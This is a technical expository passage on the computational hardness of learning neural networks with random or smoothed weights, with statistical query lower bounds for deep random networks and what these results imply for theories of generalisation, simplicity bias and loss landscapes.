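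The condition on singular values allows weight vectors to be nearly parallel. For two unit vectors at a small angle φ, the smallest singular value s_min is about φ/√2. If the condition is s_min ≥ 1/10,000, the vectors can be as little as 0.008 degrees apart, whereas high-dimensional random Gaussian vectors are nearly perpendicular. The depth-3 construction uses this freedom, since the parallel weight vectors that form its ramps are still nearly parallel after the noise is added.

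Random networks also very rarely come close to the adversary's choice. If a network has a million parameters drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, each lands within 0.001 of a prescribed value with probability below 0.0008, so they all do with probability less than 10 to the power −3,000,000. Allowing for all 2ⁿ possible seeds makes little difference, because the network has far more parameters than the seed has bits. A learner could therefore fail on every network this close to an adversary's choice and still succeed on almost all random ones.

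This theorem and the positive result for random weights also concern different levels of accuracy, so they are not directly comparable. The positive result guarantees only a constant error when the inputs are fixed in advance, while the smoothed theorem rules out polynomial-time learners that reach an error of 1/n, or one over the square root of the number of inputs. In the theorem's hard networks, always predicting 0 gives an error of at most about 1.2e⁻ᵏ. With XOR-MAJ and k of at least 124, fewer than one input in 10⁵² encodes a hyperedge, and n would have to exceed 10⁵³ before the reduction could distinguish the two cases. The theorem therefore leaves open whether smoothed networks, like random ones, have a polynomial-time algorithm for each constant accuracy.

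Whether larger noise makes learning easier is also an open question. Daniely and colleagues note that very large noise amounts to drawing the network at random, and ask whether an efficient algorithm can learn random ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs. Tensor decomposition can learn such networks when they have one hidden layer and no ReLU on the output. For deeper random networks, the positive result guarantees only constant accuracy, and the hardness proof for smoothed weights does not apply to them.

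## Random networks whose depth grows with the input

The learning algorithm for inputs fixed before the weights requires the number of layers to be constant. If it grows with the input dimension n, Gaussian weights alone can make a network hard to learn, even on uniformly random inputs independent of the weights. Das, Gollapudi and colleagues proved this in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* for networks whose units output only a sign, and for statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data. Daniely and Vardi's depth-2 theorem covers every efficient algorithm, but its inputs depend on the weights.

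The target has n inputs, each 1 or −1, and h hidden layers of n units. Each unit outputs the sign of a weighted sum, with no bias, and a final sign unit produces the label. The weights are independent centred Gaussians. (One passage of the paper makes them uniform between 0 and 1, but the introduction and the proofs use Gaussians. With uniform positive weights, a deep network would nearly always return the majority sign of its inputs, which is easy to learn.) The inputs are drawn uniformly from the half of the 2ⁿ possible strings that lie on one side of a fixed hyperplane. This keeps x and −x from both appearing, because the network always gives them opposite labels.

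### How each layer pushes two inputs apart

Take two inputs at an angle θ. The weights of one unit define a random flat boundary through the origin, which separates the two inputs with probability θ/π. In a wide layer, about a fraction θ/π of the units therefore output different signs for the two inputs. If c is the cosine of the old angle, the cosine of the new angle is about

c′ = 1 − 2θ/π = (2/π) · arcsin(c).

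Suppose that n = 10,000 and the two inputs differ in a single bit, so that c = 0.9998. Repeating the formula gives:

| Layers passed | Cosine | Angle | Chance that the next unit tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9998 | 1.1° | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.987 | 9.2° | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.898 | 26.1° | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.710 | 44.7° | 24.9% |
| 4 | 0.503 | 59.8° | 33.2% |
| 5 | 0.336 | 70.4° | 39.1% |
| 8 | 0.089 | 84.9° | 47.2% |
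| 10 | 0.036 | 87.9° | 48.8% |

If the output unit comes after ten hidden layers, the two nearly identical inputs get different labels almost half the time.

The angle grows quickly at first. When the cosine c is close to 1, with 1 − c = ε, one layer increases this gap to about 0.9√ε, so even inputs that differ in one bit are far apart after about log log n layers. Once c is small, each layer multiplies it by about 2/π, or 0.64, so it shrinks exponentially with depth.

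A real layer has finitely many units, so the cosine fluctuates around these values. In the example, the first layer separates the inputs at about 64 of its 10,000 units on average. With probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, no unit separates them, and both inputs then produce identical outputs in that layer and every later one. In deeper layers of any one network, the cosine fluctuates around zero by about 1/√n, or 0.01. Most of the proof deals with this randomness. Das and colleagues show that positive and negative fluctuations increasingly cancel, so the cosine averaged over the weights keeps shrinking exponentially.

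The same effect applies to more than two inputs at once. If k vectors entering the last layer are nearly perpendicular, their weighted sums at the output unit are nearly independent Gaussians, and the signs of these sums are nearly independent coin flips. At a depth proportional to log n, the labels of any k inputs, no two equal or opposite, differ from independent coin flips by at most about k²/√n in statistical distance, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is useful only if k is below about n^(1/4), which is 10 for n = 10,000. An efficient learner may see far more examples than that, so near-independence alone does not prevent learning. The paper leaves open whether these networks are as hard to predict as cryptographic functions.

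*Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the dimension of the boundary between the two labels in the limit of infinite width. For inputs on an ordinary sphere and units that jump from 0 to 1, the dimension is 2 − 2⁻ᴸ after L hidden layers, which is 1.5 after one layer and about 1.999 after ten. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and the whole surface has dimension 2, so after ten layers the boundary comes close to filling the sphere. A finite network of such units has a very intricate but still ordinary piecewise boundary.

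### From unrelated labels to a lower bound

Let f be the target, and let g be any fixed function with values between −1 and 1. Their correlation is the average of g(x)f(x) over the inputs, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. Squaring this average gives an average of g(x)g(y)f(x)f(y) over all pairs of inputs. When x and y differ, f(x)f(y) averages to almost zero over the random weights. The mean squared correlation is therefore exponentially small in h for every such g.

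A statistical query learner asks for the average of some function of the input and the label, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. The argument against such learners goes as follows:

1. The learner may know the input distribution, so the only new information in an answer is the correlation of f with some fixed function g.
2. Suppose the learner receives the answer 0 to every query. This is a valid answer as long as the true correlation is at most τ in size.
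3. For each query, the probability over the weights that the correlation exceeds τ is at most the mean squared correlation divided by τ².
4. With few queries, all the zeros are therefore valid for almost every network. The learner then returns the same predictor for all these networks, and it is nearly uncorrelated with most of them.

For example, if the mean squared correlation is 10⁻¹⁰ and τ is 1/100, each query has at most a one-in-a-million chance of revealing anything, so a learner that makes 1,000 queries has at most a 0.1% chance. If the mean squared correlation is multiplied by 2/π at each layer, it falls to 10⁻¹⁰ after roughly 50 layers.

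In general, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the depth h, unless the answers are exponentially precise or the learner accepts an exponentially small advantage over guessing. If h is proportional to log n, this bound is polynomial in n, so it does not rule out learning with polynomially many queries. If h grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of queries with polynomial precision is enough.

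The exponential rate in the bound is close to the true rate, because a simple linear predictor does almost as well as the bound allows. This predictor is the target with all its sign functions removed, which leaves the product of its weight matrices. Its correlation with the label is about (2/π)^(h/2), or 0.8ʰ, which is about 0.01 for 20 layers. The square of this correlation shrinks by a factor of 2/π per layer, the same rate as the cosine.

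Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, point out that the 2019 theorem establishes hardness only for the class as a whole. In their own version, which concerns typical draws of the weights, an algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 1/2 over those draws needs a number of queries exponential in the depth.

### What statistical queries leave out

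Learning the parity of a secret subset of the input bits is the standard example of a problem that is hard for statistical query algorithms but easy for another kind of algorithm. *One Network Fits All?* (2021) notes that statistical query algorithms need exponentially much data to learn parities. But each labelled example is also a linear equation in the secret, so Gaussian elimination solves the problem from slightly more than n noiseless examples, where n is the number of input bits. Gaussian elimination uses the exact label of each example, while statistical query algorithms receive only approximate averages. The lower bound for deep random networks does not rule out a similar algorithm that uses exact labels.

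*One Network Fits All?* and Das and colleagues both treat stochastic gradient descent as a statistical query algorithm. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that whether the restriction to statistical queries covers gradient descent depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ of the gradients. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can learn only what statistical query algorithms can. If b is below 1/(8ρ), it can imitate any algorithm that uses individual examples.

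With batches of 64 examples, a precision of 1/1,024 is fine enough for the second case. At the same precision and with n = 10,000, a batch would need well over nine million examples to fall clearly into the first case. Ordinary training settings can therefore lie outside the range where the lower bound applies. However, the imitation relies on a network specially built to carry out the other algorithm's computation inside its weights. Abbe and colleagues do not show that gradient descent on a standard architecture would find such a shortcut, and for deep random targets no shortcut to imitate is known.

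### Experiments with teachers and students

Das and colleagues also tested whether the training methods of 2019 could learn such networks. Their random teacher networks had 512 inputs, layers of 50 units and depths from 2 to 20, with sign, ReLU or sigmoid (S-shaped) units. Each teacher labelled ten million inputs drawn uniformly from [−0.5, 0.5] in every coordinate. The researchers built the student networks using the teacher's architecture but not its weights, and gave them either the same depth or two extra layers. They tuned the students' settings and used dropout, batch normalisation and skip connections. When the teacher had sign units, the student used ReLUs because the sign function has no useful gradient.

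The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that the student ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For all three kinds of teacher, the AUC was close to 1 at small depths and fell to 0.5 as the depth increased. For sigmoid teachers the drop was sharp, from 0.95 at depth 11 to 0.5 at greater depths. Doubling the students' width made no significant difference.

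A lack of data is unlikely to explain the failures, since there were more than 100 examples for each of the roughly 70,000 weights in a teacher of depth 20. The experiments don't match the theorem exactly, because the inputs are not bits and the hidden layers are much narrower than the input. They still suggest that the difficulty is not limited to the worst statistical query learner or to sign units. But they only show what one team's student networks could learn in 2019, and no later paper appears to have repeated the test with newer methods.

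In the closest recent work, *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extend the statistical-physics analysis of wide random teachers on Gaussian inputs to any fixed depth. They calculate that deeper targets are harder to learn even for the ideal student, which recovers the teacher's weights one layer at a time as the data increase, starting with the layer nearest the input. In experiments with one and two hidden layers, practical algorithms sometimes got stuck at worse solutions, depending largely on whether the teacher's output weights took only a few discrete values. These findings point in the same direction as the 2019 results, but the theory assumes fixed depth, so it cannot show what happens when depth grows with n.

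### ReLUs and other activations

Das and colleagues could only conjecture the exponential decay for ReLUs. Agarwal and colleagues proved it for a large family of activations σ, provided σ(z) has mean 0 and variance 1 when z is a standard Gaussian. Any common activation can be normalised this way by subtracting a constant and rescaling.

Their key quantity is the coefficient of non-linearity,

μ = 1 − (E[z·σ(z)])².

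μ is 0 for a linear activation and positive for every other activation. Once the cosine between two inputs is small, each layer multiplies it by about 1 − μ. For sign units, μ is about 0.36, so the factor is again 0.64. For a normalised ReLU, μ is about 0.27, so the factor is 0.73.

Normalised ReLUs also separate close inputs more slowly than sign units. Each layer of normalised ReLUs increases a small value of 1 − c by at most 47%, whereas each layer of sign units increases it to about its square root. For the two inputs that differ in one of 10,000 bits, the cosine drops below 0.5 after 25 layers of normalised ReLUs, compared with five layers of sign units.

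Subtracting the mean is essential. An ordinary ReLU never outputs a negative number, so after one layer all inputs share a component. In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Jakub and Nica (2023) study how the angle between two inputs then changes. In very wide layers, perpendicular inputs are 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three, and the angle keeps shrinking towards zero. At finite width it shrinks even faster, eventually exponentially. A very deep network of this kind is nearly constant, up to scale, so its sign is easy to predict. Das and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments and renormalised every layer of the teacher networks to avoid it.

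The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues also assumes that the target rescales the output of each layer to length 1 and that the learner predicts only the sign of the final output. The inputs are again half of all strings of 1 and −1. The proof requires a width at least proportional to L/(μ²δ²), where L is the depth and every pair of inputs has a cosine of at most 1 − δ in absolute value. For strings that may differ in a single bit, δ is 2/n, so the width must grow like Ln². The 2019 theorem for sign units requires a width of only n.

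Decorrelation makes a deep target network hard to learn, but it can help when it happens in the learner's own network. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can fit the training labels quickly if the inputs are nearly perpendicular in the learner's last hidden layer. In their experiments, a normalised ReLU could replace batch normalisation.

### Why constant depth is different

A normalised ReLU also satisfies the conditions of the 2023 learning theorem by Daniely and colleagues. The two theorems are compatible because the lower bound on the number of queries is exponential in the depth, and is therefore constant when the depth is constant.

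The 2023 algorithm becomes useless at large depth because the exponent in its running time contains a large constant raised to the power (i − 1)·2^(i−1), where i is the depth. This power is 8 at depth 3, 64 at depth 5 and 4,608 at depth 10.

The decay of the cosine also explains why fitting low-degree polynomials fails as depth grows. In a very wide network with inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a linear function captures a share of about (1 − μ)ʰ of the output's variance, where h is now the number of hidden layers. For normalised ReLUs this is 73% with one hidden layer, 4.5% with ten and about 0.00002% with fifty. The rest moves to polynomials of higher degree. Some constant degree captures nearly all of the variance at any constant depth, but the share captured by any fixed degree tends to zero as the depth grows.

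The theorems do not overlap for sign units, because the 2023 result requires an activation with bounded slope and the sign function jumps at zero.

At depths between constant and logarithmic, such as √(log n), neither theorem settles whether learning to constant accuracy takes more than polynomial time. Daniely and colleagues list finding an algorithm for networks of slowly growing depth as an open problem. At a depth proportional to log n, the linear predictor for sign networks still has an inverse-polynomial advantage. With 10,000 inputs and nine layers, its correlation with the label is about 0.13, which is too weak for accurate prediction but easy to detect.

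## What these results allow a theory of generalisation to claim

A theory of generalisation is meant to explain why networks that fit their training examples also predict new ones. Ideally, theorists would prove that this happens for a practical training method while assuming little about the data. Daniely and Vardi's hardness result rules out one version of such a proof, provided that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute.

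### The argument from hardness

Consider a candidate theorem: a certain training method runs in polynomial time and, for most targets with Gaussian weights, predicts well on every input distribution. It contradicts the theorem of Daniely and Vardi if all of the following hold:

1. The numbers of training steps, examples and trained weights grow at most polynomially with the input dimension n. The architecture, starting weights and optimiser make no difference, because the hardness result covers improper learners.
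2. The targets include clipped sums of about (log n)² ReLUs with independent Gaussian weights.
3. "Every input distribution" includes distributions that an adversary chooses after seeing the weights.
4. "Predicts well" means a squared error below 1/4 by some fixed margin.
5. No efficient algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with as many clauses as the proof needs.

Anyone can check the first four conditions by reading the candidate theorem. The fifth, the K-SAT assumption, is unproven, and a correct proof of the candidate theorem would disprove it. A theorist who doubts the assumption may still look for such a proof, but should expect it to be as difficult as a breakthrough in SAT algorithms.

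### Theorems that remain possible

The most productive change so far has been to fix the inputs before drawing the weights, which allows polynomial-time algorithms to learn random networks of constant depth to any constant error. Allowing constant error is not enough without this change, because even an error of 0.24 is computationally hard to achieve when the inputs may depend on the weights.

A theorem can also restrict the targets, but the restriction has to exclude nearly all random weights, because no property that most Gaussian weight matrices share makes learning efficient on every input distribution. Some rare properties do, such as all hidden units having the same weight vector.

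Other theorems bound the number of examples and ignore computing time, or bound the error only after training has finished. Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), argues that bounds of the second kind, some of them decades old, already account for much of the supposedly mysterious behaviour of neural networks. His simplest example gives every possible predictor h a prior weight P(h) before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over N training examples, every h satisfies

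test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ).

A predictor that compresses to C bits can have a prior weight of roughly 2^−C. With a million training examples, a network that compresses to 28,000 bits therefore has a test error within 0.1 of its training error, with 95% confidence. Wilson cites a bound of this type by Lotfi and colleagues, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 image dataset for a model with millions of parameters.

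The formula holds for every target, input distribution and training method. It is compatible with the hardness result because it does not guarantee that training will find a network that both fits the data and compresses well.

The table lists the main forms of theorem. Except in the last two rows, the learner must be efficient.

| Form of the theorem | Status |
|---|---|
| Error of 1/10 on every input distribution, for most clipped depth-2 targets with Gaussian weights | Excluded if random K-SAT is hard to refute |
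| The same, for all targets with some property that most Gaussian weights share | Excluded under the same assumption |
| The same as the first row, but without clipping | Undecided |
| Error of 1/10 on every input distribution, for targets with a rare property of the weights | Proved for some properties, undecided for most |
| Any constant error for Gaussian weights and constant depth, with inputs of length √n fixed before the weights | Proved |
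| The same, in time polynomial in the inverse of the error | Undecided |
| Gaussian inputs, Gaussian weights and one hidden layer, in time polynomial in the inverse of the error | Proved |
| The same, with two or more hidden layers | Undecided |
| Gaussian inputs, two hidden layers and an output ReLU, for arbitrary weights plus small noise, in time polynomial in the inverse of the error | Excluded if local pseudorandom generators exist |
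| Random sign networks deeper than log n on uniformly random bits | Excluded for statistical query algorithms, undecided for others |
| A moderate number of examples is enough for a typical random network that fits them | Proved when a narrow network can produce the labels |
| Low test error for any trained network that fits the data and compresses well | Proved for every target and input distribution |

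### Random weights and simple functions

One prominent explanation of generalisation also starts from random weights, but they are the weights of the learner's own network. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a ReLU network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven bits. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The estimated probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and the most frequent functions all had short descriptions.

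This pattern agrees with a general bound from algorithmic information theory. If K(f) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of a function f, the probability of drawing f is at most

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on f. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that training picks a fitting network roughly as random sampling would, and that real-world tasks are mostly simple. Together with the bias, this would explain why trained networks generalise.

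De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019), proved a version of the bias for very wide ReLU networks with Gaussian weights. They fix a string of n bits and ask how many bits must change before the network's answer changes. On average, the nearest string with a different answer is at least

√( n / (2π ln n) )

bits away, or about 13 bits for n = 10,000. If the bits flip in random order, simulations suggest that the answer changes after about n/3 flips. For a function chosen uniformly from all functions on n bits, the corresponding averages are one and two flips.

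Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the bias towards simple functions matters for generalisation by varying its strength. In networks with an S-shaped activation (tanh), a larger spread of the random weights weakens this bias. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple targets than those with the stronger bias, but both did badly on very complex targets.

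### Why a simple function can be hard to learn

Random networks can tend to compute simple functions and still be hard to learn, as Daniely and Vardi's target function shows. Its output is almost always 1 on long inputs chosen before the weights are drawn, but is hard to predict on inputs chosen afterwards. A function's simplicity therefore depends on which inputs are considered, and De Palma and colleagues' theorem concerns an input string fixed before the weights are drawn.

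A target can have a short description and still be hard to learn. In the K-SAT reduction, a hidden assignment of v bits completely determines each network before the random change of coordinates. By the standard counting bound, about 7,000 examples are therefore enough to identify a good predictor when v = 1,000, but no known efficient algorithm finds the assignment or an equally good predictor.

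Practical measures of complexity would not reveal this simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate K(f) with Lempel-Ziv compression, the idea behind ZIP files. If the K-SAT assumption holds, the labels of a hard sample look as complex as noise when measured with any fast compressor. A fast compressor that usually saved 20 bits on these labels could save that much on fewer than one in 500,000 sequences of coin flips, so it would distinguish the labels from coin flips and break the assumption.

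The hardness result is consistent with a version of the simplicity account in which networks generalise on targets whose simplicity a fast algorithm can detect. But that condition is probably too weak for ordinary training. The parity of all n input bits has a short description and a highly compressible table of values, but flipping any one bit changes its value. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability that a network with random weights computes it is exponentially small in n.

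### The cost of sampling

Valle Pérez and colleagues also turn the bias into an error bound for Guess and Check, the procedure that draws random networks until one fits all N training examples. Let P(U) be the probability that a single draw fits. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the procedure's average error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ ( ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2N/δ) ) / (N − 1).

For a convolutional network sorting 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two groups, the estimate of P(U) gave an error bound of 13.4%. Networks trained in the usual way had an error of 2.3%. The bound corresponds to a P(U) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰, so Guess and Check would need about 10⁶²⁰ draws. The bound is still useful because it contains only the natural logarithm of this number, about 1,400, divided by the number of examples, 10,000. For the same type of network on CIFAR-10, the bound was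 48.5%, which corresponds to nearly 10²⁹⁰⁰ draws.

The bound therefore limits how much data sampling needs, but not how long sampling takes. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply the bound to real training by informally assuming that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption on images, film reviews and radar data. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and recorded how often each set of predictions on the test inputs appeared. These frequencies correlated closely with the probabilities they estimated for random sampling. However, they discarded every run that failed to fit the training set within a maximum number of steps. The experiments therefore show which solution training finds when it succeeds, but not how often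 or how quickly it would succeed on harder targets. In the 2018 experiments on seven-bit functions, plain SGD never reached zero training error, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used two variants instead.

Under the K-SAT assumption, no efficient method can sample in this way on every dataset, because such sampling would learn more than the assumption allows. Buzaglo and colleagues consider a narrow teacher network and a wider student whose weights can each take Q values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and all its other hidden units have zero output weights, whatever their input weights are.

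Suppose the teacher and student networks have 1,000 inputs, the teacher has ten hidden units, the student has 10,000, and each weight can take 256 values. Only 20,011 of the student's ten million weights and biases then need particular values for it to match the teacher. The bound implies that, with about 1.1 million examples, a randomly drawn student that fits them will have an error below 10%, with 90% confidence. Drawing students until one fits could take up to about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

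Now let the teacher be one of Daniely and Vardi's random networks, with each weight equal to r or −r, and round its output to 0 or 1. A sampled student would predict this teacher well on every input distribution after a polynomial number of examples. An efficient method that sampled students almost uniformly would therefore learn these networks, contradicting the hardness result. SGD may still come close to uniform sampling on images or text, but proving this would require using some property of those data.

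### Fitting labels without predicting them

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing the true labels with random ones. The networks still reached zero training error, with only moderately more computation. Random labels have no pattern that carries over to new images, so fitting the training set well cannot by itself explain generalisation.

No efficient algorithm can distinguish a hard target's labels from coin flips, and a training run is an efficient algorithm. The number of training steps, the final training loss and the size of the weights must therefore follow nearly the same distribution for both kinds of labels. If a wide network usually fits coin-flip labels on these inputs, it must also usually fit the hard target's labels in about the same time, but it then predicts new labels hardly better than chance.

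A small network trained by an efficient method fails differently on hard targets, by not fitting the training set. Suppose it has the same form as the target, with 1,024 inputs, 100 hidden units and 32 bits per weight. By the counting bound, about 23 million examples are enough to ensure, with 90% confidence, that any such network that fits them is wrong on at most 10% of new inputs. An efficient method that could find a fit for networks of every size would therefore be an efficient learner, and no efficient learner exists for hard targets.

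One proof may correctly show that wide networks can always fit their training data, and another that small networks generalise when they fit theirs well. But the two proofs apply to different networks, so a theorist cannot combine them to guarantee that one efficient method will generalise on all targets.

Wilson recommends bounds that distinguish true labels from random ones, and the compression bound does so on image data. It cannot guarantee low test error on a hard target, because if the trained network fitted the labels and compressed to a small file, training would have learned the target, contradicting its hardness.

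### A loss landscape without bad local minima

Theorists have often tried to explain successful training by the shape of the loss function, which assigns an error to each setting of the weights. Gradient descent reduces this error in small steps and can get stuck in a bad local minimum, where the error is lower than at all neighbouring points but higher than at the best solution. A proof that no bad local minima exist may not be enough to guarantee efficient learning.

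*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman and colleagues, September 2026) shows that a benign loss landscape does not rule out worst-case hardness. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the vectors from its branches using a function that is linear in each vector separately. These networks can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parities, so the class contains targets that are hard for gradient descent.

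The paper proves that every local minimum is a global one if its weights have the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this condition if it holds at the start. Even without the condition, a path along which the loss never increases leads from any imperfect solution to a better one. The proof checker Lean has verified the first result.

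The difficulty can come from saddle points, where the loss surface is flat but a way down exists. For the parity of n bits, the paper examines the point where every weight is 1/2. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 64 bits the exponent is 33, so halving the distance cuts this bound by a factor of more than eight billion. Near this point, gradient descent gets almost no information about which direction leads down.

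These theorems assume a squared loss averaged over all inputs and a target that the network can represent exactly. The paper gives examples in which bad local minima appear when the theorems' conditions fail. It does not prove that saddle points cause the difficulty for every hard target. Still, one class of models is enough to show that a loss landscape without bad local minima does not guarantee fast learning.

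### Objections

The hard inputs are artificial and nobody would collect them as data, so the theorem has limited implications for practice. Hardness on some input distributions does not imply that training will fail on photographs, but it does mean that a proof of success must assume something about the photographs. Mingard and colleagues, who support the simplicity account, accept this and conclude in their 2025 paper that good generalisation needs structured data as well as a bias towards simple functions. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, by which all learners do equally well when averaged over all possible targets. The hardness result goes further because it holds even when the targets are limited to small networks, which are a tiny fraction of all functions.

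Another objection is that trained weights are not random. Martin and Mahoney reported in 2018 that the weight matrices of large trained networks have far more very large singular values than independent random weights would. Other measurements show that some features of random networks persist after training. De Palma and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and found that the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different answer still grew like √(n/ln n). Correctly classified images were also farther from such inputs than misclassified images were.

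The hardness theorem doesn't apply directly to trained weights, but it implies that features they share with most random weights cannot by themselves make learning efficient on every input distribution. Trained networks are also unusual targets, because an efficient method has already found each of them from data. Their existence shows that some functions are learnable on some natural inputs, which is consistent with every theorem discussed here.

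A third complaint is that the results are asymptotic. The K-SAT reduction works only for enormous networks, so it establishes nothing definite about a network with 1,000 inputs. But most theorems that guarantee polynomial running time also concern growth rates, so an asymptotic lower bound is enough to contradict them. It might not contradict a guarantee limited to networks of a fixed size.

Lower bounds for particular training methods can be much more concrete. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) study gradient descent on a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. The initial weights are Gaussian, and each step adds a little Gaussian noise. The target is a single known function, such as the parity of all the input bits. They prove, with explicit constants, that the method fails on any sufficiently large parity.

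For example, a network with 2,000 input bits and 3,000 hidden units might be trained for a million steps, with a step size of 0.01 and noise with standard deviation 0.01. The average product of its output and the parity (written as 1 or −1) is then below 10⁻⁴⁸ in absolute value, except with probability below 10⁻⁴². For a perfect network the average would be 1, and this network is wide enough to compute the parity exactly. Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently, so the failure is due to the training method. Unlike Daniely and Vardi's theorem, the result does not limit other algorithms.

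### The debate over deep learning theory

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues led theorists to seek bounds that depend on the trained network, such as on the size of its weights. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter found that several of these bounds became worse with more training data, even as the actual error fell. They also constructed a learning problem in which gradient descent generalises well but no bound of the usual type, which must hold for all plausible solutions at once, can show this.

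Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Wilson holds that older tools, such as the compression bound, avoid these problems and that generalisation never needed rethinking, though he does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. In 2026 Simon, Kunin and colleagues proposed a different programme, learning mechanics, in which theorists would work more like physicists, using simplified models and limiting cases to predict measurable quantities such as training curves. Some critics replied that this is too modest because it does not try to explain why training produces capable systems.

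The hardness results give theorists a good reason to stop looking for one efficient method with a guarantee on every input distribution, even when the target network's weights are random, but not to stop looking for guarantees under stated assumptions about the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems, and Furman and colleagues ask what structure in real-world targets makes them learnable. A useful answer would have to identify a property that real datasets have and Daniely and Vardi's hard samples lack, and prove that an efficient training method succeeds on data with that property.
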